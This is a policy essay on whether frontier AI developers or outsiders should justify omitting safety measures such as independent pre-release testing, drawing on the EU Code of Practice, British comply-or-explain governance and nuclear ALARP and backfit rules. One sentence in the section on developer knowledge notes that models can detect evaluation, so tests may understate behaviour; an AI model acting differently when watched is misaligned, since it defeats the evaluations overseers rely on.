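# Who must justify leaving out a safety measure in frontier AI

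## Two ways to assign the burden of justification

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) classes them as the most capable foundation models, which are models that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can serve many applications. Developers take steps to keep frontier models from causing serious harm. They test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, train it to refuse such requests, and guard the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. The law leaves much of the choice among these steps to the companies, which may or may not have to justify to anyone why they left one out.

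Developers record much of what they do in two kinds of document. A frontier safety framework is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and which safeguards those capabilities require. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A system card, or model card, is the safety report a developer publishes with a particular model. In its April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that several biology tests indicated the models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

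### Two defaults for one safeguard

One safety measure is outside testing before release, in which people independent of the developer examine a model for dangerous capabilities and try to get around its safeguards. A developer might want to skip this because testing takes weeks and means showing an unreleased product to outsiders, and because a competitor may be about to launch.

Under one default, the justify-adoption rule, outside testing does not happen unless a legislator, a regulator, a large customer or the company's own safety staff makes the case that it is worth its cost. If nobody does, the company releases the model without the testing and owes no explanation.

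The justify-omission rule sets the opposite default, so outside testing happens unless the developer gives a written reason for leaving it out. This written statement is called an omission rationale. British company law has a similar rule, "comply or explain", under which a company either follows a code's provision or publishes its reason for not doing so.

The European Union's Code of Practice requires developers who sign it to justify leaving out independent evaluation. The code is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable models to meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from such models, unless one of two exceptions applies. A developer can show that the model is at least as safe as a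 suitable reference model, such as one that has already passed a full risk assessment. It can also show that it searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. In that case, it must count the missing tests as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. The exceptions do not include expense or a rival's launch date.

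### Four strengths of obligation

A rule that puts the burden on the developer can be weak or strong, depending on what the developer must do with its reasons.

| Obligation | What a developer that skips outside testing must do | What happens if its reasons are poor |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | State that no outsider tested the model | It has given no reasons to judge |
| Duty to explain | State why as well | Readers can criticise it; the release stands |
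| Burden of persuasion | Convince a named reviewer, such as a regulator | The reviewer can reject the reasons, possibly after release |
| Prior approval | Convince the reviewer before release | The model stays unreleased |

Disclosure and a duty to explain mostly require the developer to spend time writing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends 15 such process-based objectives because documentation requirements are generally far less burdensome than rules about the product itself, and because large developers have already publicly promised to do much of the underlying work. To the objection that paperwork is a slippery slope to heavier regulation or lawsuits, the paper replies that human decision-makers would still have to act on the evidence before any later rule could follow. That is a fair answer to the claim of inevitability, but a company's lawyers can foresee who might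 act on the explanation, which gives them a reason to keep it short and vague.

A burden of persuasion requires someone to read the reasons and be able to reject them, which costs the reviewer money too. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff, and complained that nobody in the responsible office was assigned to track developments at the frontier. A regulator without the staff to judge the reasons for leaving out a measure will in practice enforce only a duty to explain, even if the rule sets a burden of persuasion.

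Prior approval also determines what happens while the two sides argue, which is a separate question from who bears the burden of justification. American special-education law separates the two. When parents challenge a school district's plan for a disabled child, the statute keeps the child in the current placement until the hearing is over, but it does not assign the burden of proof, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005). For a frontier model, the equivalent choice is whether the public can use it during the review.

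*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on states' duties under international law, takes the strongest position, that governments should not authorise AI products until they fully understand the potential adverse effects, including existential threats. Read literally, that would keep every frontier model off the market, because the science of testing them is still immature. Most proposals for prior approval would require something a developer could provide, often a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

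### When the burden changes the outcome

Suppose a safety measure would avert harm worth between $2 million and $40 million, and nobody can narrow the range before release. Under the justify-adoption rule, whoever wants the measure has to show that it is worth its cost even on the low estimate, so the developer adopts it only if it costs less than $2 million. Under the justify-omission rule, the developer has to show that the measure is not worth its cost even on the high estimate, so it may leave the measure out only if the cost exceeds $40 million.

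| Cost of the measure | Justify-adoption rule | Justify-omission rule |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Adopt | Adopt |
| $10 million | Omit | Adopt |
| $50 million | Omit | Omit |

Who carries the burden decides the outcome at $10 million, but makes no difference at $1 million or $50 million. The burden matters only when the cost falls within the range of uncertainty, so it decides more cases as that range widens. For frontier AI the range is very wide. Bommasani and colleagues report that some experts think risks such as AI-enabled biological attacks are decades away, while others think society-scale harm could come within months.

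The two rules also lead to different mistakes. If the measure costs $10 million, the worst outcome under the justify-adoption rule is forgoing $40 million of protection to save $10 million, a net loss of $30 million. The worst outcome under the justify-omission rule is spending $10 million to avert $2 million of harm, a net loss of $8 million. If the measure costs $35 million, the worst loss is $5 million under the justify-adoption rule and $33 million under the justify-omission rule. The worst losses are equal at a cost of $21 million, the midpoint of the range. Someone who thought every figure in the range equally likely, and who cared only about the average result, would adopt the measure at any cost below $21 million. By that standard, the justify-adoption rule leads to too few measures being adopted, and the justify-omission rule leads to too many.

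The example sets a demanding standard of proof, since the side with the burden has to win even on the estimate least favourable to it. With a milder standard, the burden matters much less. If that side only had to show that it was probably right, the burden would decide only ties. Both rules would then lead to adoption at $10 million, because with every figure equally likely, there is a 79% chance (30/38) that the measure averts more harm than it costs. The standard can also be made stricter, as in British nuclear regulation, where disproportion factors allow an operator to leave a measure out only if its cost is well above its benefit.

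Ordinary civil courts are near the mild end, and *Schaffer* is a rare case in which the evidence was actually tied. Brian Schaffer's parents wanted his school district to pay for a private school. The administrative judge put the burden of persuasion on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court held that the burden lay with the district, the same judge reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. The U.S. Supreme Court majority then put the burden back on the party seeking relief and remarked that very few cases are so closely balanced. That remark holds for disputes in which both sides can gather evidence about one child, but it is much less reassuring when applied to a model whose possible harms nobody has yet observed.

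### What the developer knows

The most common argument for placing the burden on developers is that they know their own systems best. They hold the test results, including unpublished ones, and know which safeguards failed in development. According to Bommasani and colleagues, frontier developers have the fullest information about their models' capabilities and risks. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds the same premise behind several otherwise different proposals, from safety cases to markets where developers would have to buy compliance services. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* takes this premise from Judge Weeramantry's dissent in the *Nuclear Tests* litigation between New Zealand and France, where he reasoned that the party threatening irreversible damage may hold most of the information about it.

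If outsiders must justify a safety measure, a company can avoid adopting it by staying silent about the risks. Bommasani and colleagues describe something similar in two other industries. Tobacco companies paid for public statements stressing doubt about the harms of smoking while their own research confirmed those harms. ExxonMobil described projections of global warming as speculative while its own researchers were making them with 63% to 83% accuracy. Bommasani and colleagues do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. However, AI companies have the same incentive to stay silent, and a justify-omission rule reverses it because a developer that stays silent must then adopt the measure.

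Lawyers distinguish the burden of production, the duty to produce evidence, from the burden of persuasion, which decides who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Developers' superior knowledge is a very good reason to make them produce evidence, but a weaker reason to make them lose every close case. The Schaffers argued that their school district knew more than they did. The Supreme Court called this their most plausible argument but rejected it because the statute already let parents inspect the records and obtain an independent evaluation of their child. By that reasoning, giving outsiders access is an alternative to shifting the burden. For AI, that would mean outside testing, which is itself one of the safety measures a developer may want to omit.

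There is also a lot that developers don't know. Models can often detect that they are being evaluated, so a developer's own tests may understate what a model will do in use, and training logs don't show how a harm would spread through society. A developer with inside knowledge and a product to sell may also slant its account. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from the tobacco industry's record that disclosure needs independent verification.

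### Who writes the list

A developer cannot explain every safety measure it leaves out, because the number of possible measures is unlimited. A duty to justify omissions therefore needs a list of expected measures, and whoever writes the list decides what counts as an omission.

Developers often write the standard themselves, in their frontier safety frameworks. METR compared the twelve policies that existed in December 2025. All twelve covered safeguards on deployed models, and nine set conditions for halting a deployment. Seven committed the company to drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing, so that the results would not understate the danger. If a company must explain only departures from its own framework, the other five could test a model without trying to draw out its full capabilities and have nothing to explain. Each commitment a company adds is another it may have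 to justify departing from, so the company with the fewest commitments has the least to explain.

Industry custom may be no safer a source for the list of measures a developer must justify leaving out. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI systems, describes an American case about tugboats without radio receivers. The court held that the operators had a duty to listen for weather warnings, which available radios would have picked up, whether or not other tugboat companies did so. In effect, the court added an item to the list after the accident. Such a rule protects the public from a complacent industry, but a developer learns what it should have justified only after somebody sues.

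People outside the AI companies led the drafting of the European list. Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald chaired work on the safety chapter with six vice chairs, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), and developers and civil society commented on successive drafts. The first draft required signatories to ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment, for example by the Commission's own AI Office, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. One submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, objected that the drafters' expectations about "non-restrictive" access for evaluators went far beyond current norms, under which companies admit selected assessors on strict conditions. The final text provides for "adequate" access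 and includes the two excuses described above. This sequence doesn't prove that lobbying produced the change, but it does show companies and drafters contesting single adjectives. They had good reason to, because under a justify-omission rule the adjective determines what a company will later have to explain.

### Precaution and permissionless innovation

These technical choices reflect two general attitudes to new technology. The best-known statement of one is *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), by the American policy analyst Adam Thierer. He holds that society should allow experiments with new technologies by default, and that those who favour precautionary regulation must explain why it should stop an experiment in advance. In the Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), he wrote that policy defaults should be closer to green lights than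 to red ones.

Thierer's main argument concerns opportunity cost, the benefits people give up by choosing one course over another. Until 1989, the rules of the early internet barred commercial use. The rule-makers meant well but could not picture what they were preventing, and the loss became visible only after the ban ended and online commerce took off. Thierer adds that societies learn by trial and error and usually adapt. In testimony for the congressional hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer (2025) accused European regulators of treating entrepreneurs as "guilty until proven innocent" and warned that paperwork favours large firms over small ones. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues more moderately that legislating for new technology is sometimes sensible, but that people more often want to legislate before they have good reason to.

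Supporters of precaution argue that some harms, such as deaths in a pandemic that a model helped someone start, cannot be repaired afterwards. They add that evidence about a fast-moving technology tends to arrive late, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. Thierer defines the precautionary principle as a demand that developers prove their inventions will cause no harm at all, which is close to the literal reading of *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. Other versions are milder. Signatories of the EU code recognise the principle mainly for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, and agree to take current trends in model development into account when they identify risks.

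The two camps are closer on some points than their slogans suggest. Thierer's testimony leaves room for "light-touch" federal rules on AI, possibly including transparency requirements, and so for the weaker obligations in the table above. He also accepts precautions where regulators can show that a development could have irreversible, immediate and catastrophic consequences, according to Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*. Some frontier risks are plainly irreversible and catastrophic, so the dispute is over whether they are immediate. But his rule requires regulators to show this, and the companies hold much of the evidence. Without at least a duty on companies to disclose and explain, regulators would struggle to use the exception even where Thierer would want them to.

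The opportunity-cost argument is also stronger against some measures than others. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would pause AI development for an indeterminate period, according to the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), which opposes it. A pause of unknown length could mean giving up a great deal, so its sponsors should expect to argue for it at length. The EU code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations of a model. A developer would give up far less by waiting that long for an outside test, and it is reasonable to ask one that refuses to explain why.

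## British company law: comply with the code or explain why not

Comply or explain has applied to companies listed on the London Stock Exchange since the 1990s. The code covers matters such as who sits on the board and who sets the directors' pay, rather than product safety. Comply or explain is still useful evidence about the justify-omission rule, because researchers have graded what British and German companies wrote about more than 2,000 departures from their codes.

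### From the Cadbury Report to the 2024 code

The rule followed several corporate scandals, including the collapses of the conglomerate Polly Peck, the bank BCCI and Robert Maxwell's media group. The London Stock Exchange and the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which now maintains the code, set up a committee under the industrialist Sir Adrian Cadbury. In its 1992 Cadbury Report, the committee asked listed companies to state each year whether they complied with a code of best practice and to give reasons for any departures.

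The Cadbury committee wanted a single standard without forcing it on companies it didn't suit. Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts (2009) point out in *Applying 'Comply-or-Explain'* that this design spares the rule-makers from having to foresee every exception. Each company decides whether a provision fits, and its shareholders decide whether they believe its explanation. The committee expected smaller companies in particular to need the option to explain instead of comply.

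Later committees demanded more of the explanation. According to Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors, in 1995 the Greenbury committee required companies to "explain and justify" a departure, and in 1998 the Hampel committee wanted explanations to reflect a company's special circumstances. The Combined Code brought this work together in 1998 and became the UK Corporate Governance Code in 2010. The current edition, which took effect in January 2025, contains broad principles that every company must apply and 41 more detailed provisions. Companies can choose between complying and explaining only for the provisions.

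More than 50 countries have imitated the Cadbury code, and British regulators are still applying its central rule to new areas. Wright (2026) reports in *FCA moves to ‘comply or explain’ approach for UK sustainability reporting* that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial markets, adopted the rule for listed companies' sustainability reports in September 2026.

### A company with an executive chair

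The chair leads the board, and the board supervises the chief executive. A chair who has worked with the same executives for fifteen years may find it hard to challenge them. Under the code, the chair should therefore be independent on appointment, should not also be the chief executive (Provision 9), and should leave within nine years of first joining the board (Provision 19).

One company in the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) departed from both provisions by keeping an executive chair, who helps to manage the business as well as leading the board. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's *FRC guidance on comply or explain reporting*, the UK Listing Rules require such a company to disclose the departure and give its reasons in its annual report. This company wrote that its chair had unique experience and strategic value, and it listed safeguards, including clearly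 defined responsibilities and oversight of the chair's double role. The FRC praised the explanation as comprehensive and well reasoned.

A much less detailed explanation can also be accepted. In 2001 the housebuilder Wilson Bowden, whose chairman was also its chief executive, told shareholders that the board considered the code's requirements satisfied and that combining the two roles did not disadvantage the company. The statement included no information that would help a reader check it.

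The explanations are meant for shareholders, who can question the board, vote against re-electing the chair, or sell their shares. Many take advice from proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote at company meetings. One of the largest, ISS, writes in *The FRC’s Annual Review of UK Corporate Governance Reporting* that it often bases its British recommendations on the quality of a company's explanation. But a shareholder who finds an explanation poor cannot make the company rewrite it, and needs a majority of the votes to remove a director.

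The FRC maintains the code, but it cannot reject an explanation or make a company replace its chair. It reads a sample of about 100 annual reports each year, publishes examples of good and bad practice, and issues guidance. The FCA, which makes the Listing Rules, can act against a company that gives no reasons, but it does not judge whether the reasons are good. In the terms used above for AI developers, the company has a duty to explain but no burden of persuasion.

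Shareholders are a sensible audience for these explanations because bad governance costs them money. They would be a worse audience for a developer's reasons for skipping a safety test, because they would profit from an early launch while much of the harm could fall on people who own no shares.

### Compliance rose

*Corporate Governance in the UK* (Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno, 2005) followed 245 non-financial companies from the FTSE 350, an index of large British companies, between December 1998 and June 2004. It checked each available annual report against eight provisions, making 10,288 checks in total. Companies complied in 8,712 cases, or 84.7%. The share of companies that met all eight provisions rose from less than 10% in 1998 to 56% in 2004.

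The best evidence that the code contributed to the rise comes from comparing provisions. Two of the eight were new or much stricter in 1998. One called for a senior independent director to whom shareholders could take concerns, and compliance rose from 57% to 92%. The other cut directors' notice periods from the three years allowed by the Cadbury code to one, and compliance rose from 35% to 80%. Compliance with the audit committee provision, which the Cadbury code had already largely covered, barely changed. If companies had been improving their governance generally, compliance with that provision should have risen too, unless it was already about as high as it could go.

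This is still weaker evidence than an experiment would give. Every listed company came under the code at once, so there was no comparison group, unlike in the studies that asked doctors to justify antibiotic prescriptions in writing. The American accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom also put pressure on boards in the same years.

Many British companies still combined the posts of chair and chief executive in 1992, according to the FRC's *What constitutes an explanation under Comply or Explain* (2012). Seidl and colleagues examined reports from around 2006 by 129 large British companies and found that only six departed from the code's provision separating the two posts. The FRC also credits the code with making fully independent audit committees normal in Britain well before EU law required even one independent member.

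However, companies do not always comply when they say they do. HSF Kramer's *FRC report on improving comply or explain reporting* (2021) says the FRC found an unexpectedly high number of companies that claimed full compliance but could not demonstrate it in their own reports. A company that wrongly claims to comply avoids both the measure and the explanation, and a shareholder who reads only the compliance statement has no reason to look further.

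Counts of companies that depart from the code can also mislead. In the FRC's reviews, the number of companies reporting at least one departure fell from 73 in 2022 to 63 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 25 in 2025. Most of the 2024 fall came from a single provision, on aligning executives' pension contributions with those of other staff, according to the FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2024* (2024). The count then rose to 39 companies out of 100, according to the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026), with departures most often over the chair's independence, the chair's tenure or reviews of the board's performance. This was the first review under the 2024 code, and the FRC had spent part of the year encouraging companies to use their freedom to depart, so the rise does not necessarily mean that governance got worse.

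### Explanations stayed poor

Explanations improved much less than compliance. Companies gave no explanation for 17% of the 1,576 departures that Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found, although the rules required one. The researchers counted an explanation as good if it contained specific facts about the company that a reader could check, whether or not the business logic was sound. For most provisions, only about two departures in ten met even that generous test. Another six in ten had a general explanation, such as Rentokil Initial's statement in 1998 that long service contracts were in the company's best interests.

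The average quality of explanations did improve after 2001, but individual companies hardly changed what they wrote. Most kept the same explanation from year to year until they complied. The average rose because companies with poor explanations complied sooner than companies with good ones. The duty to explain therefore seems to have worked mainly by getting companies with the weakest explanations to comply, rather than by teaching companies to reason better.

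Seidl and colleagues studied the reasons companies give for departing from a code. They read the reports of 257 of the largest listed companies in Britain and Germany, mostly for 2005 and 2006, and sorted 708 departures by the explanation given. Two of the researchers coded passages independently and compared their results. German law at the time required companies only to disclose a departure, though the German code recommended explaining it, so the study roughly compares a duty to explain with a duty only to disclose.

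| What the company wrote about the departure | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 15% | 39% |
| A description of what it did instead, without a reason | 17% | 8% |
| A reason with no content | 9% | 9% |
| An objection to the provision itself | 7% | 19% |
| A reason tied to the company's own situation | 52% | 22% |
| A general or legal difficulty, or unclear information | 1% | 3% |

British companies were far more likely than German ones to give a reason that fitted their own case. The reason was often temporary, such as a director leaving early and putting the board out of balance. The legal duty probably explains some of the gap in missing reasons, but the countries also differed in other ways. The German code was only a few years old, the German companies were smaller, and many had a controlling family that could ask its questions in private. The duty had no visible effect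 on empty reasons, which made up 9% in both countries. For example, the German company CeWe Color said it was departing from a provision because it wished to maintain its existing practice.

The two studies give rather different impressions of British explanations, partly because they judged them differently. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues looked for checkable facts, while Seidl and colleagues mostly classified the type of argument. Seidl and colleagues also sampled only the very largest companies. The studies nearly agree on how often companies gave no explanation at all, at 17% and 15% respectively.

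A wider 2009 study by the consultancy RiskMetrics for the European Commission covered 270 listed companies in 18 member states and surveyed directors' bodies and shareholders, according to GUBERNA's *Study on Monitoring and Enforcement Practices in Corporate Governance*. The European Commission's *The EU corporate governance framework* (2011) summarises the results, calling most explanations unsatisfactory and monitoring insufficient in many member states. Regulators and institutional shareholders still widely supported comply or explain, according to the law blog post *Europe* (2009). The FRC responded by informally reviewing about 60 British annual reports, and conceded that the doubts were sometimes justified in Britain too.

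The complaints have changed little since. In 2023 the FRC was still finding companies that departed from the code without explanation or with unconvincing stock phrases, according to FM magazine's *UK FRC*. In November 2026 the FRC again said that the quality of explanations was inconsistent and needed to improve.

A company can also explain itself well and still have a poor record. The code recommends that an outsider review the board's performance at least every three years, and in its 2025 review the FRC compared two explanations for not doing this. In the weak one, the company only described an anonymous internal questionnaire and called it sufficient. In the stronger one, the company disclosed that an external review had been due in 2021, that it had put the review off each year because of changes on the board, and that it would decide what to do during 2025. The second company was much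 more open, but by its own account it was about four years late. Its disclosure is valuable because it tells readers enough to object, but the board has still gone without the review.

### Whether the companies are better run

Evidence on this is thin. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues compared the shares of two groups of companies. The first group complied fully with the code or gave specific explanations for departing from it. The second departed with a general explanation or none. The first group's shares returned about 5% a year more, and the gap exceeded 12% a year when the researchers compared companies of similar size and market value relative to assets. Companies that complied did not significantly outperform those that departed, so the quality of the explanation seemed to matter more than the departure.

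A gap of 12% a year is large enough to call for caution. The researchers had not adjusted for momentum, the tendency of recently rising shares to keep rising, which they expected to differ between the groups. They saw a poor explanation as a sign of poor governance, and did not argue that writing a better one would make a company more profitable. They also thought shareholders were missing this sign, because investors who acted on it would have moved share prices until the gap closed.

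A company's performance may also affect how far investors tolerate its departures from the code. MacNeil and Li (2006), in *Comply or Explain*, studied companies with a long record of departing from the code and considered how far a strong share price served as their justification. They concluded that investors tend to accept departures while a company performs well. Seidl and colleagues consider the study unsystematic and too dismissive of companies' explanations, some of which were very good.

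The supermarket chain Morrison fits MacNeil and Li's account closely. It departed from six of the eight provisions that Faure-Grimaud and colleagues examined, had no non-executive directors and no audit committee, and explained this badly or not at all. Shareholders apparently raised no objection while results were good. In July 2004, after taking over its rival Safeway, Morrison issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history, and it soon issued three more. Shareholder pressure then led it to appoint its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four more by September. By July 2005 the shares had trailed the FTSE 100 index by nearly 40%. Shareholders enforced the code only after losing a lot of money, and they demanded compliance rather than a better explanation.

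Waiting for bad results before questioning a departure from the code is tolerable when the loss is a fall in the share price. But a company that leaves out a safeguard against a rare catastrophe can be expected to have a long run of good results even if the safeguard is badly needed.

### Boilerplate, and the case for flexibility

Critics say the British system encourages some companies to justify departures from the code with standard wording that could apply to any company. They say it encourages others to comply with provisions that don't suit them because explaining is more trouble than it is worth. The FRC accepted much of this criticism in 2026. It acknowledged that companies, investors and advisers had come to view departures with suspicion, and said that companies therefore declare full compliance even where another approach would serve shareholders better.

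Changes in share ownership may have made this worse. In the Institute of Directors' article *From principles to prosperity*, a former supporter of the rule from the fund manager Standard Life Investments argues that it is out of date. Large index funds hold shares in thousands of companies and have few staff to discuss the circumstances of any one of them. They can count departures from the code quickly, but reading the explanations takes a lot of staff time. A company that expects its explanation to go unread has little reason to depart from the code, however good its case. The article proposes dropping the provision-by-provision test and having companies explain how they applied the code's broad principles. That would remove the pressure to tick boxes, but also the list that lets readers see when something is missing.

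Defenders reply that the code is designed to allow departures. Mark Babington, the FRC's director of regulatory standards, said of the 2026 results that the number of departures matters less than whether investors get a clear and convincing explanation. *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'* (Hinks, 2015) reports an argument by Sir Win Bischoff, a former FRC chairman, that because companies can depart from the code when they need to, it can set more demanding standards than a hard rule, which has to be mild enough for every company to obey. Bischoff added that 94% of companies had met all of the provisions, or all but one or two, in 2014.

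Explanations can also improve the code. Many companies once refused to follow a provision that kept the chairman off the committee setting executives' pay. The code's drafters considered the objections, decided that the chairman belonged on the committee, and changed the provision. But not every objection should change the code. Over 40% of the German companies that Seidl and colleagues studied departed from a provision requiring directors to pay part of any claim on their liability insurance. Several called the provision counterproductive, but their directors had an obvious financial interest in avoiding it.

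Faure-Grimaud and colleagues suggest a way to decide where flexibility is worth having. For each provision, they divide the number of specific explanations by the number of departures with no explanation. A high ratio, as with the provision on the senior independent director, means that companies are using the freedom for good reasons. When companies departed from the minimum share of non-executive directors, they more often gave no explanation than a specific one, and 98% of companies complied with that provision. The researchers conclude that little would be lost by making it compulsory.

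The objection that companies comply merely to avoid explaining is weaker for safety measures than for governance. A firm that splits the roles of chair and chief executive against its own judgement may end up worse run. When a developer runs an outside test only to avoid having to justify skipping it, the developer bears a cost, but the public gains some protection. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the test costs and how many other measures are on the list.

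### The EU's attempted repair

In 2011 the European Commission responded to the RiskMetrics findings with two ideas, described in the blog post *Comply or explain depends on* (2011). The first was to require companies to give detailed explanations and describe what they did instead. The second was to let monitoring bodies check how informative the explanations were and order companies to complete them.

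In its 2014 recommendation on the quality of corporate governance reporting, the Commission adopted almost all of the first idea. It said that for each departure, a company should explain how it departed, why, and how it made the decision internally. If the departure is temporary, the company should say when it expects to comply. If it adopted another measure instead, it should explain how that measure serves the provision's purpose. A statement like Wilson Bowden's would meet almost none of these recommendations.

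The Commission was more timid about the second idea. Its non-binding recommendation encouraged member states to monitor explanations efficiently within their existing arrangements. Officials still could not reject a company's poor explanation unless national law already gave them that power. The British experience suggests that advice on content has little effect on its own. The FRC has published similar advice repeatedly, and in 2024 it was still urging investors and proxy advisers to do their part (FRC 2024). Seidl and colleagues had already concluded in 2009 that comply or explain needs powerful external monitors. The EU also had to decide who may reject a poor reason when it wrote its code of practice for frontier AI models.

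## Nuclear safety: British and American rules compared

A British company can depart from the governance code even if it gives its shareholders a poor reason. The operator of a British nuclear plant, by contrast, must convince a regulator, and sometimes a court, that it was right to leave out a safety measure. In the United States, once a plant has its licence, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must generally show that a new requirement is worth imposing. The two countries therefore apply opposite defaults to much the same technology, though other differences between them also affect what operators build.

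### Britain: "so far as is reasonably practicable"

The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires every employer in Great Britain, including those that run reactors, to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually speak of reducing risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means much the same.

The accepted meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a widow's claim under the Coal Mines Act 1911. The Act required mine owners to keep the roof and sides of every underground road secure. An owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to prevent the breach, according to CASCAIDr's 2017 summary of the case. Lord Justice Asquith compared the owner's decision to a pair of scales, with the risk on one side and the money, time and trouble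 needed to avert it on the other. The owner is excused only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk, so the owner must still take a measure whose burden somewhat outweighs the risk.

Section 40 of the 1974 Act sets the same burden in criminal cases. If prosecutors charge an employer with failing to do what was reasonably practicable, the employer must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

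The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) enforces the duty at nuclear sites. Its guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, summarises the test in two questions: what more could the operator do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't it do that? The answer to the second question is an omission rationale, which ONR expects to find in the safety case that a site licence requires. Operators are supposed to start with the safest option, record the alternatives they considered, and look at partial versions of a measure before rejecting it altogether.

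The guide also limits which costs an operator can count against a safety measure. Lost profit can be included, but if the work only lengthens a planned shutdown, the operator may include only the profit lost on the extra days. An operator cannot argue that it is short of money, because ONR holds every operator to the same standard whatever its size or resources.

Inspectors work from a list of expected measures, which they call relevant good practice. The list draws on approved codes, official guidance, technical standards and established industry practice. "Good" means good enough to satisfy the law, and best practice can go beyond that. An operator may use a different measure, but ONR does not usually accept weaker protection, and a calculation that the usual measure costs too much will not normally justify leaving it out. For new or unusual plants, the list is only a starting point, and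 the operator has to argue much more of its case from first principles. A frontier AI developer under such a rule would often be in that position, because many of its safeguards have not been in use for long.

### Disproportion factors

The law does not say how far a cost must exceed a benefit before the disproportion is gross. John Locke, a former head of Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), suggested figures at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor in the 1980s. He said an operator should accept a cost of up to three times the benefit for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested a factor of about two where the risk is low and about ten where it is high. HSE still describes these figures as rules of thumb and has no formula for gross disproportion.

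*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), commissioned by the Prime Minister, describes a slightly different practice. The factor is ten where a risk is at the edge of what ONR considers unacceptable, and falls to one where the risk is "broadly acceptable", which makes the test an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Below the broadly acceptable level, ONR seldom asks for more, although the operator's legal duty continues.

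Judges have also disagreed about whether the disproportion must be gross at all. In a 2011 Supreme Court case, Lord Mance called the phrase "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". Fingleton reports that people disagree about whether the remark binds other courts. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, points out that any change to the test would matter well beyond the nuclear industry. Without the word "gross", employers would still have to prove their case under section 40, but doing so would be easier.

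### The United States: the backfit rule

A backfit is a new or changed requirement, or a new staff interpretation of an old one, that the NRC imposes on a plant after the operator has relied on the earlier rules. According to the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, requires the NRC to carry out a systematic, documented analysis first. The NRC may then require the change only if it finds that the change would substantially increase the overall protection of public health and safety or of national security, and that the costs are justified. The version on FindLaw shows that these include indirect costs.

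Besides moving the burden of justification, the American requirement of a substantial increase in safety can exclude a cheap measure whose modest benefit is well worth the cost. A British operator would have to adopt the same measure because the British test sets no minimum benefit, although an inspector might not think it worth pursuing.

The NRC's 1990 guidelines set out two exceptions. The compliance exception covers changes that bring a plant into line with requirements it should already have met. The adequate protection exception covers changes needed to keep the public adequately protected. Under either exception, the NRC does not have to show that the safety gain is worth the cost. Whether it has to justify the cost therefore depends largely on where it draws the line for adequate protection. If a plant falls below that line, the operator cannot object to the expense, but if the plant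 is just above it, the NRC must show that the safety gain is both large enough and worth the cost.

The guidelines also cover a second rule, which requires the NRC to justify its requests for information. This adds to the NRC's burden, because the operator holds much of the information the regulator needs about a plant. AI regulators would face a worse version of this problem if they had to justify both each safety measure and each question about a model.

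The American approach is reasonable. The NRC says in later guidance that formal review brings discipline and predictability and makes the best use of both sides' resources. A company that has built a plant to one set of rules has a fair complaint if the regulator rewrites them without a good reason. Britain gives older plants less protection. ONR expects operators to compare older plants with modern good practice, even if the standard did not exist when the plant opened. It may accept that an upgrade is not worthwhile because the plant is due to close, but the closing date must be irrevocable and typically no more than ten years away.

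### One filter under both tests

Britain assessed the design of Hitachi-GE's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor before any had been built there. During the assessment, the designers added high-efficiency air filters to the exhausts from the radioactive waste building and the fuel-handling area. Fingleton calls the change expensive and puts the reduction in radiation dose at one ten-thousandth of the legal limit.

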